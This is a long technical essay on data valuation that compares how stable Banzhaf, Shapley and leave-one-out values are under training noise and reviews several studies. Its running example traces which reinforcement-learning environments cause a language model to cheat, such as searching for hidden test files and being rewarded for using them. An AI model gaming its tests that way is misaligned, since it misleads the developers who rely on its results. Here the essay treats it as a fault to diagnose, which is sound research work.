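The table compares these variances in units of σ²/m. For leave-one-out, the developer divides the runs equally among the n + 1 required subsets.

| Value and estimator | Formula | 10 players | 20 players | 2,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf, MSR | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
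| Banzhaf, simple sampling | 4n | 40 | 80 | 8,000 |
| Shapley, chosen subset sizes | (Σ 1/√(s(n − s)) + 2/n)² | 5.8 | 6.7 | 9.5 |
| Shapley, permutation sampling | 2n | 20 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Leave-one-out, equal repeats | 2(n + 1) | 22 | 42 | 4,002 |

With good estimators for both, the standard deviation of a Shapley value is about 1.2 times that of a Banzhaf value with 10 players and 1.3 times with 20. The ratio never exceeds π/2, or about 1.6. The published safety margins at 20 players differ by a factor of 39, but they apply to a developer who has already trained on all of the roughly one million subsets. Most of those subsets contain about half the players and are of little use for estimating the Shapley value, so a developer who can choose the subsets does not have to train on so many of that size.

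Li and Yu's analysis leads to the same constants. The number of runs in their guarantee is proportional to a quantity D, which depends on the semivalue and the distribution of sizes. With the best distribution for each value, D approaches 4 for the Banzhaf value and π² for the Shapley value as n grows.

The result reverses if the developer estimates both values from a single pool of runs, with subset sizes that are best for the Shapley value. With 20 players, the size-sorted averages then give a Banzhaf value with a noise variance of about 13σ²/m, twice that of the Shapley value. To get the Banzhaf value's small advantage, the developer has to choose the subset sizes for it before training.

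### Differences between subsets

The table leaves out the error from sampling the subsets. MSR averages scores from subsets with different true utilities, and these differences act like additional noise. If the true utility has variance v² across random subsets, the total variance of a value under MSR is about 4(σ² + v²)/m.

For example, suppose that each of 20 environments adds 0.05 to the cheating rate regardless of the others, and that σ is 0.10. Random subsets contain different numbers of environments, so their true cheating rates vary with a standard deviation of about 0.11. This raises the variance under MSR from 0.040/m to about 0.088/m. The Shapley value is more stable in this example. Its estimator with chosen sizes has a variance of 0.067/m, because it compares averages within each size and all subsets of the same size have the same true rate.

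Regression restores the Banzhaf value's lead because it accounts for the other 19 environments, which brings the variance back to nearly 0.040/m if m is much larger than n. So the advantage of at most 1.6 in standard deviation assumes that the developer uses a good estimator for the Banzhaf value too.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

These formulas are relevant to Wang and Jia's best-known result, a comparison of 20 CIFAR-10 images across five seeds. The images came from a training set of 2,000 in which 10% of the labels were wrong. Ranking consistency was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, 0.038 for the Shapley value and nearly zero for leave-one-out. Wang and Jia also counted how many of the highest- and lowest-ranked images kept their place in all five repetitions. The share was below 10% for leave-one-out and the Shapley value even when they counted the whole top half, where chance would give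 about 6%.

Wang and Jia estimated Banzhaf values with MSR and Shapley values with permutation sampling, using 50,000 samples for each method. If a sample is one subset to train on, as their description suggests, 50,000 samples make only 25 random orders of 2,000 images. Each Shapley value then uses 25 marginal contributions, while each Banzhaf value uses all 50,000 scores. According to the formulas, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.28σ for a Shapley value and 0.009σ for a Banzhaf value, a ratio of about 32. With well-chosen subset sizes, the ratio would have been about 1.5.

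A factor of 32 is enough to account for the whole gap. The expected correlation between two noisy measurements of the same quantities is V/(V + E), where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the noise. A correlation of 0.856 implies that E is about 0.17 times V. Multiplying the standard deviation of the noise by 32 multiplies E by about 1,000, which lowers the correlation to 0.006. Banzhaf values with as much noise as permutation sampling produces would therefore have looked as inconsistent as the Shapley values did. This calculation is rough, since Spearman correlation uses ranks and the Banzhaf and Shapley values may differ in their true spread, but it means that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the semivalue from that of the estimator.

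The design of the repetitions also favored MSR. Wang and Jia drew the subsets once and trained five models on each, one per seed. This isolates the effect of training randomness, as they intended, but all five repetitions share the same sampling error. If the subsets containing a certain image happened to include better images alongside it, that image ranks too high in all five repetitions, which raises the consistency score without making the ranking more accurate. This affects MSR more than permutation sampling, because MSR's sampling error depends on how much accuracy varies between whole subsets, and that variation is large compared with the effect of one image.

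Wang and Jia acknowledge that their results depend on the estimators, and say they used the best-known estimator for each value to limit this dependence. That was reasonable, since Li and Yu's estimator did not yet exist.

Two further tests have the same difficulty. In one, Wang and Jia varied the noise by averaging between 1 and 50 training runs per subset, using 200 points from a tabular dataset and 500 CIFAR-10 images. The Banzhaf ranking stayed closest to its low-noise reference, and its lead grew with the noise. Every value had a budget of 2,000 subsets, which for 500 images amounts to four random orders. In the other, on 500 handwritten digits, MSR rankings settled faster than those of two Shapley estimators as the number of samples grew. This test compares convergence speed, so it supports MSR more directly than it supports the Banzhaf value.

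The test on ten synthetic points had no sampling error, but it exaggerates the Banzhaf value's advantage for a developer who can choose which subsets to train on. When both values are computed from the utilities of all 1,024 subsets, the noise in the difference between two points' values is 2.7 times as large for the Shapley value as for the Banzhaf value. If each value is instead estimated from 1,024 training runs on the subset sizes that suit it best, the ratio is about 1.2.

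### Does a stable ranking help in practice?

Wang and Jia also tested whether the values are useful in two tasks on 13 classification datasets. They compared the Banzhaf value with leave-one-out, the Shapley value and four versions of Beta Shapley, a family of semivalues that shifts weight toward small or large subsets. They omitted Beta Shapley on the four largest datasets because it was numerically unstable there.

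In the reweighting task, they rescaled the values to lie between 0 and 1 and trained a new network on examples selected with probability proportional to those values. The Banzhaf value gave the highest accuracy on 10 datasets and tied with the Shapley value on another. Its gains over the Shapley value were small, ranging from zero to 2.4 percentage points with a median of 0.7.

The other task was to find mislabeled examples. Wang and Jia changed 10% of the labels and flagged the 10% of examples with the lowest values. They scored the flags by F1, which combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabeled with the share of mislabeled examples that are flagged. Random flagging would score about 0.10. The Banzhaf value had the highest score on 6 of the 13 datasets, and Wang and Jia describe its overall performance as the best.

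The results by dataset size suggest that the estimator also contributed to this. The Banzhaf value scored higher than the Shapley value on all four of the largest datasets, though its scores were only 0.16 to 0.22. On the nine smaller datasets, which have 200 examples each, the two values scored higher on four each and tied on one. The largest difference among these was on a dataset of wind measurements, where the Shapley value scored 0.57 and the Banzhaf value 0.36. Noise from permutation sampling grows with the number of players, so it could explain this pattern by lowering the Shapley value's scores on the large datasets.

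### An independent replication

Semmler and de Benito Delgado (2024), in *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation*, replicated the study that proposed classwise Shapley values and added the Banzhaf value. Classwise Shapley values separate an example's effect on its own class from its effect on other classes. The replication used nine datasets with 128 or 500 training examples, mostly with logistic regression, and repeated each valuation 20 times with newly sampled subsets. Training was deterministic, so any change in the rankings came from sampling, not from training seeds.

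Semmler and de Benito Delgado measured stability as the share of the top k% of examples that stayed in the top k% in all 20 repetitions. For Beta Shapley and the ordinary Shapley value, both estimated by permutation sampling, essentially no examples did. The Banzhaf value was generally more stable, though classwise Shapley values did better on several datasets. Leave-one-out was almost perfectly stable because it involves no sampling, although it had been the least consistent value in the CIFAR-10 experiment. They considered stability poor overall and concluded that most methods needed a larger budget.

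This time the Shapley values had the advantage in computation. MSR used 5,000 evaluations of the utility, which Semmler and de Benito Delgado put at two orders of magnitude fewer than the other semivalue methods used. Even so, Banzhaf values identified the most influential examples better than classwise Shapley values did on eight of the nine datasets, judged by how sharply accuracy fell when they removed the top-ranked examples. They also estimated Banzhaf values by permutation sampling, which took much more computation and gave comparable or worse results. Because both methods estimated the same semivalue, this comparison is direct evidence of how much the estimator matters.

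The Banzhaf value did poorly at finding mislabeled examples. Semmler and de Benito Delgado suspect that a few wrong labels rarely appear in small subsets and have little effect in large ones, so averaging over all subsets with equal weight hides them. They are unsure of this because the rankings were unstable.

### Comparisons without estimation error

For some simple models, one can compute the values exactly, without an estimator. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, did this for a classifier that labels each new example by a vote among the k most similar training examples. Such a classifier has no training phase and no seeds. Only the nearest neighbors affect a prediction, so an algorithm can count, without listing them, the subsets in which an example changes the outcome. The fastest version of the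 method handled a million training examples within ten hours, while computing exact Shapley values for the same utility was infeasible at 10,000.

Zhang and colleagues measured the error of two sampling methods for the Banzhaf value by comparing the estimates with exact values. Estimates from random subsets converged faster and more steadily than estimates from random orders, which agrees with the replication.

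They then compared the values themselves on 12 datasets. When they removed the highest-ranked examples, the Banzhaf and Shapley values were often the two best. When they built up a training set from the highest-ranked examples, all the game-theoretic values performed about equally. So without seed noise or a poor estimator, the Banzhaf and Shapley values were about equally useful for choosing data.

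The definition of the utility had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues mostly used a "hard" utility, which counts each prediction as right or wrong. A "soft" utility records the share of neighbors with the correct label. With the soft utility, Shapley values were much better at identifying the labels that had been deliberately changed. But many of those examples had little influence on any prediction, and correcting their labels barely improved accuracy. Fewer of the lowest-ranked examples under the hard utility had altered labels, yet changing their labels raised accuracy considerably.

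## Noise that changes with the amount of training data

Wang and Jia's theorem treats errors on all subsets alike and assumes that the better player is clearly better at every subset size. In real training, the seed noise and the effect of adding a player change with the amount of data, so the most stable ranking comes from a semivalue that puts its weight on the subset sizes where the effects are largest relative to the noise. Researchers disagree about which sizes those are.

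### How signal and noise determine the best weights

Let δ(s) be the average swap effect between players i and j at subset size s, and let v(s) be the noise variance of its estimate. A semivalue divides a total weight of one among the sizes. If size s gets weight W(s) and the errors at different sizes are independent, then

gap = Σ W(s) · δ(s)

noise variance of the gap = Σ W(s)² · v(s)

*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* derives the matching variance formula for a single player's value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap is largest relative to its standard deviation when W(s) is proportional to δ(s)/v(s).

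With one training run on every subset, the estimate at size s averages C(n − 2, s) swap effects. If the seed variance and δ(s) are the same at every size, the best weights are therefore proportional to C(n − 2, s), which again gives the Banzhaf value. A size with larger effects or less noise should get more weight.

If a developer can do only a fixed number of paired runs, each comparing S ∪ i with S ∪ j, and swap effects vary little between subsets of the same size, all the pairs should use the one size where δ(s) is largest relative to the standard deviation between seeds. Suppose swapping two environments changes the cheating rate by 0.05 at every size, and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.10 for subsets of five environments and 0.05 for subsets of fifteen. Comparing the two environments then takes a quarter as many runs with subsets of fifteen as with subsets of five. If the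 swap effect at fifteen were only 0.025, the two sizes would be equally good.

A semivalue that satisfies the consistency axiom cannot put all its weight on subsets of one intermediate size, because it is a mixture of weighted Banzhaf values, whose random subsets vary in size. A single weighted Banzhaf value comes closest, since it has the smallest spread of sizes for a given average. With 21 players and w = 0.25, its random subsets contain 5 of the other 20 players on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

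### Beta Shapley and the case for small subsets

Kwon and Zou (2022), in *Beta Shapley*, argued that most of the weight should go to small subsets. They draw the inclusion probability t from a beta distribution, a two-parameter distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. In their notation, Beta(α, β) includes each other player with an average probability of β/(α + β). Beta(1, 1) is the Shapley value. Beta(16, 1) favors small subsets, with an average probability of 1/17, and Beta(1, 16) favors large ones, with 16/17.

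In a dataset of 200 examples, Beta(16, 1) adds each example to subsets of about 12 others on average. With 20 environments, it would give 46% of its weight to the empty subset and 26% to subsets of one environment, so it would mostly measure the effect of each environment alone or with one other.

Kwon and Zou's argument starts from a theorem about Δⱼ, an example's average marginal contribution to all subsets of j − 1 others. They treat those others as random draws from a larger population. If j grows more slowly than √n, and under a technical condition that they checked numerically, the variance of Δⱼ approaches

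j² · ζ₁ / n

where ζ₁ is the variance that any one of the other examples causes in the expected marginal contribution. Since the average size of Δⱼ usually shrinks as j grows, they expect the signal-to-noise ratio to fall.

The theorem alone does not establish this, because ζ₁ also depends on j and usually shrinks. Suppose the model and its utility are both the average of the training numbers. Adding a number z to k others changes the average by (z − their mean)/(k + 1). Averaged over all subsets of size k, the change is (z − m)/(k + 1), where m is the mean of all the other numbers in the dataset. Its expected size and standard deviation are both proportional to 1/(k + 1), so the signal-to-noise ratio is the same at every subset size, even though the theorem applies.

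Experiments provide stronger evidence. In simulations with 500 examples, the ratio generally fell as subsets grew, for both regression and classification. Kwon and Zou also changed 10% of the labels in datasets of 200 examples and compared the marginal contributions of clean and mislabeled examples. The two groups' contributions differed clearly in small subsets, but their 95% confidence bands overlapped in every dataset once subsets exceeded about 150 examples.

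Kwon and Zou then used the values to find wrong labels in 15 datasets. The average F1 score was 0.458 for Beta(16, 1), 0.411 for the Shapley value, 0.228 for Beta(1, 16) and 0.178 for leave-one-out. Measuring only the effect of adding an example to one other example gave 0.442, slightly lower than Beta(16, 1). They attribute this to training that fails with so little data. The Shapley value did best at one task, choosing which points to remove from the full dataset, where behavior in large subsets matters more.

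Tian and colleagues found a similar pattern in data selection. Values that favor small subsets worked well for choosing a small share of the data but got worse as the share grew. Values that favor large subsets tended to be worse at every share. One explanation they offer is that a single example barely affects a model trained on a lot of data, so its marginal contributions may be noisier.

None of Kwon and Zou's results concern seed noise. They used logistic regression and support vector machines, trained on features from a pretrained network when the data were images. Wang and Jia describe this logistic regression as deterministic. The noise in the theorem comes from which other examples happen to be in the dataset, so it would exist even if every training run gave the same result. A developer whose runs vary between seeds needs to measure separately how that variation depends on subset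 size.

### Kronecker noise and the best weighted Banzhaf value

Li and Yu replaced the assumption of equal noise with a model in which training noise can grow or shrink as players join. Their model describes the noise with three numbers, while a full covariance matrix for 10 players would have 524,800 distinct entries.

Each player j has two random factors with mean zero, a(j) for when the player is absent from S and b(j) for when it is present. The error in U(S) is the product of one factor from each of the n players. For players A, B and C, the error in the utility of the subset AB is b(A) · b(B) · a(C). The factors of different players are independent, and every player has the same 2×2 covariance matrix, with variance σ11 for the absent factor, variance σ22 for the present factor and covariance σ12 between them. Li and Yu call this Kronecker noise, after the Kronecker product, which builds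 the covariance matrix of the errors for all subsets from copies of the 2×2 matrix.

The error in the utility of a subset with s players has variance σ22ˢ · σ11ⁿ⁻ˢ, so each added player multiplies the variance by σ22/σ11. If σ22 is smaller than σ11, larger training sets give less noisy scores.

Under this model, the error in a player's weighted Banzhaf value is itself a product:

error in φ(i) = (bᵢ − aᵢ) · Π [(1 − w) · aⱼ + w · bⱼ]

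where the product runs over all the other players j. Only the terms in square brackets depend on w, and each has the variance

(1 − w)² · σ11 + 2w(1 − w) · σ12 + w² · σ22

This is smallest at

w* = (σ11 − σ12) / (σ11 + σ22 − 2σ12)

An investor can use the same formula to divide money between two assets to minimize risk. Here the two assets correspond to the subsets with a given player and the subsets without it.

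Li and Yu prove a more general result that covers all semivalues. They measure the uncertainty in the whole list of n values by its entropy, which describes how widely a random quantity is spread. For a given covariance matrix, the entropy is largest when the noise is Gaussian, and it then depends only on the determinant of the matrix. Li and Yu therefore look for the semivalue that minimizes this determinant. If σ12 is smaller than both variances, the weighted Banzhaf value with w = w* does so, and it is the only semivalue that does when there are more than three players. At w*, the errors in different players' values are also uncorrelated.

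If σ11 = σ22, then w* = 0.5 for any covariance, so the ordinary Banzhaf value is the best choice, which agrees with Wang and Jia.

### A worked case

Suppose that σ11 = 1.5, σ22 = 0.5 and σ12 = 0. Each added player cuts the noise variance to a third, and

w* = 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.75

The most stable value then comes from subsets that contain three quarters of the other players on average, because larger subsets have less noisy scores. If the two variances are swapped, smaller subsets have less noisy scores and w* is 0.25.

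The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between the values of two of the 10 players, when a developer computes each value from one training run on each of the 1,024 subsets. The errors on different subsets are uncorrelated in all three columns.

| Value | Noise falls with size (1.5, 0.5) | Equal noise (1, 1) | Noise rises with size (0.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.077 | 1.41 | 6.2 |
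| Shapley | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, w = 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.024 |
| Banzhaf | 0.077 | 0.088 | 0.077 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, w = 0.75 | 0.024 | 0.22 | 0.72 |

Compared with the Banzhaf value, the right w reduces the noise to about a third, but the wrong one multiplies it by nine. The Banzhaf value is therefore a sensible choice for a developer who does not know whether noise rises or falls with subset size. In the first column, it is no more stable than leave-one-out, which uses only two of the 1,024 runs to compare a pair of players. If the noise fell any faster, leave-one-out would be more stable.

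Like the safety margin, w* assumes that the developer has scores for all 2ⁿ subsets. The best choice is different when the number of runs is fixed. If the noise is as in the first column and the swap effect is the same at every subset size, each added player makes a paired comparison less noisy, so the developer should compare the players in the largest subsets. For the same number of pairs, the leave-one-out gap has 1/26 of the noise variance of the gap for w = 0.75 and 1/256 of that for the Banzhaf value.

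Another limitation is that the entropy criterion depends only on the noise. If noise falls as the training set grows but the effect of each player falls faster, w* gives more weight to large subsets even though the signal-to-noise ratio is highest in small ones.

### Tests of the prediction

Li and Yu first added artificial Kronecker noise to the utilities of 10 data points, using the variances 1.5 and 0.5 in both orders and a range of covariances. For each semivalue, they compared the ranking from the noisy utilities with the true ranking. The formula predicted well which semivalue would be most robust, and it was not always the Banzhaf value.

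They then fitted the model to real training noise on two small datasets, iris and phoneme, again with 10 training points. For each dataset they drew 128 random orders of the points and added the points one at a time, training with 128 seeds at each step. The fitted w* was 0.526 for iris and 0.534 for phoneme. The weighted Banzhaf values with these weights had the highest ranking consistency and the lowest variance of those tested.

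This only weakly supports adjusting w, because both predictions are so close to 0.5. Under the fitted model, moving from 0.5 to 0.534 would reduce the standard deviation of a value by at most about 2%, unless the errors on different subsets were negatively correlated. The fit also takes about 180,000 training runs if training is done separately at every step, enough to train 176 times on each of the 1,024 subsets.

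### The best w on 20 larger datasets

In a larger study, Li and Yu measured ranking consistency directly, without fitting a noise model. They report results for 20 datasets with 1,000 training examples each, or 2,000 for two image datasets, after changing 20% of the labels. They used a small neural network for the images and logistic regression for the rest, and trained for one pass through the data. The seed determined the initialization and the order of the examples. Each estimator used 400,000 utility evaluations. Li and Yu averaged ranking consistency over all 45 pairs of ten seeds, and tried values of w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.

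| Dataset | Most consistent w | Consistency at that w | Banzhaf consistency | Shapley consistency | Best w for finding wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bioresponse | 0.00 | 0.997 | 0.948 | 0.122 | 0.05 |
| gas | 0.05 | 0.959 | 0.729 | 0.063 | 0.10 |
| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.680 | 0.581 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| letter | 0.50 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.197 | 0.05 |
| 2dplanes | 0.80 | 0.950 | 0.839 | 0.256 | 0.05 |
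| phoneme | 0.85 | 0.783 | 0.588 | 0.325 | 0.05 |

Across the 20 datasets, the most consistent w ranged from 0.00 to 0.85. It was below 0.5 on 16 datasets and above 0.5 on three. The ordinary Banzhaf value (w = 0.5) was the most consistent only on the handwriting dataset letter. Its consistency was at least 0.56 on every dataset, and using the best w instead raised consistency by a median of 0.07.

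These gains are somewhat inflated, because Li and Yu picked the best w using the same ten rankings they scored it on. A developer has to choose w before seeing the results. With 21 candidates, one is likely to beat the Banzhaf value by luck alone, although luck is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one on the gas dataset.

The estimator puts small w at a disadvantage, which makes the good results there more convincing. For m runs with equal noise, MSR with probability w has a noise variance of σ²/(m · w(1 − w)), which is about five times as high at w = 0.05 as at w = 0.5. Even so, w = 0.05 gave the most consistent values on four datasets. At w = 0, an example's value is the score of a model trained on that example alone minus the score of an untrained model. These values were the most consistent on two datasets, and Li and Yu computed them exactly with about 1,000 evaluations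 instead of 400,000.

The Shapley value's consistency was far lower throughout, between 0.002 and 0.325, but it was estimated by permutation sampling. With 1,000 players and independent errors of equal size, permutation sampling gives estimates with about 200 times as much variance from noise as the size-sorted estimator that Li and Yu published a year later. The Beta Shapley values came from another estimator that doesn't share runs between players. The study is therefore good evidence about which w to use, but it can't show how stable the Shapley value would be with a better estimator.

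Kronecker noise is a doubtful explanation for the small values of w. If errors on different subsets were uncorrelated, w* = 0.2 would require the noise variance to quadruple with every added example, which is impossible over 1,000 examples. The model can produce such values when the errors are strongly correlated. For example, σ11 = 1.001, σ22 = 1.004 and σ12 = 1 also give w* = 0.2, but the variance grows only 20-fold over 1,000 examples. A simpler explanation is that the effect of one example may shrink faster than the noise as the training set grows, as Kwon and Zou's results suggest. w* does not account for this. Li and Yu say that the noise in these experiments is more complicated than their model.

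### Consistency and usefulness

The best w for finding wrong labels differed from the most consistent w on all 20 datasets. It was 0.05 on 13 datasets and at most 0.15 on four more. With 1,000 examples, w = 0.05 means training on about 50 examples at a time, which agrees with Kwon and Zou's preference for small subsets.

On 2dplanes, a synthetic dataset, the value with w = 0.80 was the most consistent, but the value with w = 0.05 found wrong labels best, with an F1 score of 0.609. The Shapley value was less consistent than the Banzhaf value (0.256 compared with 0.839) but found wrong labels better, with an F1 score of 0.412 compared with 0.346. Beta(16, 1) also found wrong labels better than the Banzhaf value on seven datasets, and on six of those its ranking was less consistent.

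This is possible because consistency only measures whether repeated runs agree. A value can reliably rank examples by something unrelated to their labels. A developer who tunes w for consistency alone may therefore get a stable ranking that doesn't measure what they want to know. The problem is worse if the behavior of interest depends on joint effects that small subsets rarely contain.

### Can very small training sets give a clear signal?

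Two studies from 2023 give different impressions of the smallest subsets. In *On the Reproducibility of Data Valuation under Learning Stochasticity*, Wang, Kang and colleagues measured the signal-to-noise ratio under stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. The signal is the change in performance from adding one example, and the noise comes from training itself. The ratio was highest on very small training sets, which for CIFAR-10 meant 15 or fewer images. They designed a new value, TinyMV, around this pattern and report that its rankings were more reproducible than those of existing methods.

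Watson, Kujawa and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation*, trained a small convolutional network for classifying images 1,000 times on the same ten examples and recorded the marginal contribution of one more example. The contribution averaged −0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The standard error of that average is about 0.004, so even 1,000 runs were too few to distinguish the contribution from zero. Shapley values for the same task were often between 0.0001 and 0.001, and reducing the standard error even to 0.001 would take about 20,000 runs. The losses were all worse than random guessing would give, and Watson and colleagues concluded that the network had learned nothing meaningful from so few examples.

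The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the signal-to-noise ratio could be very low at ten examples and lower still at a thousand. Watson and colleagues ran this test at only one size. But they drew the opposite practical conclusion and recommend small to medium sizes, because the smallest sets produce mostly noise and they expect the effect of one example to shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the training set. Their value, δ-Shapley, averages marginal contributions only within such a range of sizes. One version used subsets containing between a third and two thirds of the data, close to the sizes that get most of the weight in the Banzhaf value.

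The better recommendation probably depends on the model. An untrained network has to learn everything about images from its training set, so with ten examples its score depends mostly on its random starting weights. A classifier on top of a pretrained network only has to learn how existing features relate to the labels, so a few examples can be enough. Kwon and Zou's image classifiers were built this way, which may be why small subsets worked so well for them.

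Watson and colleagues' results also suggest that pretraining matters. They pretrained a network on 1,000 other examples from the same task and then valued 100 examples using subsets of about 20. The resulting values had a correlation of 0.84 with ordinary Shapley values and took a quarter of the computing time. But they kept the order of the training examples fixed in these comparisons, so the correlation is weak evidence about stability between seeds.

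Reinforcement learning of language models also starts from a pretrained model, and a single environment can contain hundreds of tasks. Training on one or two environments is therefore probably more like the pretrained case than like training a new network on ten images. The image experiments cannot show whether the reinforcement learning runs are less noisy.

### Measuring the noise before choosing the weights

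A developer cannot measure the noise on all 2ⁿ subsets. But if the noise depends mainly on subset size, the developer can estimate it from a small sample of subsets at each of a few sizes.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how to do this with as few as two seeds per subset. Their aim was to test methods that predict how a model's outputs depend on its training data. The standard test correlates the predictions with the outputs of models retrained on random subsets, and seed noise lowers that correlation. To correct for this, they compute the variance between seeds within each subset and average it over all subsets. They then subtract the noise from the variance between subsets, which leaves the variance due to the data. With R seeds per subset,

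signal variance = variance of the subset averages − noise variance / R

Two seeds give only a very rough estimate of the noise on any one subset, but averaging over many subsets makes the estimate accurate. The correction reproduced the results of the usual five-seed test with two to five times fewer training runs.

On subsets containing half of the data, the median ratio of noise variance to signal variance across test examples was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Seed noise therefore made up about 77% of the variance for the image classifier, 16% for BERT and 28% for GPT-2. Both language models had been pretrained, which may explain part of the difference, but the tasks and architectures also differed. The signal in these ratios is the difference between whole subsets, and the effect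 of one training example is far smaller.

Measurements at one subset size cannot show which sizes deserve more weight. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) compared several subset sizes for a very small language model and found that the variation between seeds fell rapidly as the subset grew. The seeds also determined which data went into each subset, so some of the decrease may come from larger subsets being more alike. A fall in noise is a reason to favor large subsets only if each player's effect falls more slowly than the noise.

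A developer could combine these approaches by training with two seeds on 20 subsets at each of five sizes, for 200 runs in total. If the noise is roughly normal, the estimated noise variance at each size would have a standard error of about 32%. That is precise enough to detect a threefold difference between two sizes, but not the differences of 10% to 15% per player that Li and Yu's fitted values of w* would imply for uncorrelated errors. The signal, meaning each environment's effect, is harder to measure. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.10, the 40 runs at one size would give each effect a standard error of at least 0.03, so the developer would have to average over many environments to learn how their effects change with subset size.

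Li and Yu ended their 2023 paper by calling for a principled way to choose the most robust or most effective value in advance. In 2026, Tian and colleagues still listed the choice of semivalue as a question for future work.

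## Joint effects and other things a stable score can miss

How a player's effect changes with subset size depends on how the players combine. An environment may cause cheating only when combined with certain others, or it may be one of several that would each cause it alone. Semivalues give very different values in these two cases. Even a value with little noise can miss the behavior a developer is looking for.

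### Two simple joint effects

Suppose a behavior depends on only t of the n players. The utility is 1 if the behavior appears and 0 if it doesn't. In one case, the behavior appears only if the training set contains all t players. In another, any one of them is enough.

With this utility, a player's semivalue is the probability that adding it to a random subset of the others makes the behavior appear. If all t players are needed, this happens exactly when the subset already contains the other t − 1. A subset that includes each player with probability w contains all of those with probability wᵗ⁻¹, which is therefore the weighted Banzhaf value. (The same result follows from a general formula that Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, derive for any utility.) Setting w to 0.5 gives the Banzhaf value, and setting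 it to 1 gives leave-one-out. The Shapley value is the average over all w from 0 to 1:

∫ wᵗ⁻¹ dw = 1/t

Random orders give the same answer, because the player that completes the set is equally likely to be any of the t.

If any one player suffices, adding a player matters only when the subset contains none of the other t − 1, which has probability (1 − w)ᵗ⁻¹. For t of 2 or more, the results are:

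| Value | All t needed | Any one suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley | 1/t | 1/t |
| Banzhaf | 1/2ᵗ⁻¹ | 1/2ᵗ⁻¹ |
| Weighted Banzhaf | wᵗ⁻¹ | (1 − w)ᵗ⁻¹ |

Banzhaf and Shapley values can be identical in cases that need different remedies. Suppose training on three environments together produces a cheating rate of 40%. If the cheating requires all three, removing any one ends it. If any one is enough to cause it, the developer has to remove or repair all three. Each environment has a Banzhaf value of 0.10 and a Shapley value of 0.133 in both cases. Its leave-one-out value is 0.40 in the first case and 0 in the second, so leave-one-out is worth computing alongside Banzhaf or Shapley values.

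The two patterns can also occur together. For example, one environment might teach a model to search for hidden test files, and three others might each reward it for using what it finds. Cheating requires the first environment and at least one of the other three. Leave-one-out gives the first environment a value of 1 and each of the others 0. The corresponding Banzhaf values are 0.875 and 0.125, and the Shapley values are 0.75 and 0.083. A developer who relied on leave-one-out would find the environment that teaches searching but none of the three that reward cheating.

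Behaviors like these break the condition in Wang and Jia's theorem that the better player must be clearly better at every subset size. With 10 players and t = 3, if all three are needed, the average swap effect between one of them and an irrelevant player is s(s − 1)/56 for subsets of size s. This is zero at sizes 0 and 1, 0.21 at size 4 and 1 at size 8. If any one of the three suffices, the pattern is reversed, and the effect is zero at sizes 7 and 8. In both cases, the pair is not τ-distinguishable for any positive τ, so the theorem gives no guarantee about its order.

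The proof assumes that the smallest possible gap between two players is the same under every semivalue. Here, when all t are needed, the gap is 1 for leave-one-out but 1/2ᵗ⁻¹ for the Banzhaf value. So even if a developer has trained on every subset, the Banzhaf value tolerates only 2^(n/2 − t) times as much disturbance as leave-one-out. This advantage disappears when t reaches half the number of players.

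### Signal and noise together

The advantage disappears much sooner when the number of runs is fixed. Suppose a developer has m runs to value 10 environments, and seed noise gives every score an independent error with standard deviation σ. A Banzhaf value estimated by maximum sample reuse (MSR) then has a standard deviation of 2σ/√m, and a well-sampled Shapley value has one of about 2.4σ/√m.

For leave-one-out, the developer should train more often on the full set than on each set with one environment missing, because every value depends on the full set's score. The best allocation gives the full set √n times as many runs as each of the others. The standard deviation of each value is then (√n + 1)σ/√m, or about 4.2σ/√m.

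Dividing each signal by its noise gives the following ratios for a behavior that needs all t environments, in units of √m/σ:

| Value | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Shapley | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The Banzhaf value is clearly the best for an environment that acts alone and slightly better than leave-one-out for a pair. For groups of three or more (t ≥ 3), its loss of signal outweighs its lower noise, and both of the other values do better.

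The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of these ratios. Suppose the behavior changes the score by σ when it appears, and the developer wants each responsible environment's value to be two standard deviations above zero. With t = 3, this takes about 69 runs for leave-one-out, 209 for the Shapley value and 256 for the Banzhaf value. With t = 4, leave-one-out still needs 69, but the Shapley value needs 372 and the Banzhaf value needs 1,024. These figures exclude the error from sampling the subsets, which adds about 9% to the variance of the Banzhaf value at t = 3.

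Leave-one-out does relatively worse with more players because it has to divide its runs among more subsets, but it still beats the Banzhaf value at t = 3 with up to 48 players. The Shapley value beats the Banzhaf value at t = 3 with fewer than about 30 players, and at t = 4 or higher with any number.

If any one environment is enough on its own, the ratios for the Banzhaf and Shapley values don't change, but leave-one-out has no signal, no matter how many runs the developer does.

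### Choosing w for a joint effect

A weighted Banzhaf value can detect combinations better by training on most of the players at once. Under MSR, its noise has a standard deviation of σ/√(m · w(1 − w)). For a behavior that needs all t players, the ratio of signal to noise is therefore

wᵗ⁻¹ · √(w(1 − w)) · √m/σ

Raising w makes it more likely that a subset contains the other t − 1 players, but it leaves fewer runs without the player being valued. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives (2t − 1)/w = 1/(1 − w), so the best choice is

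w = 1 − 1/(2t)

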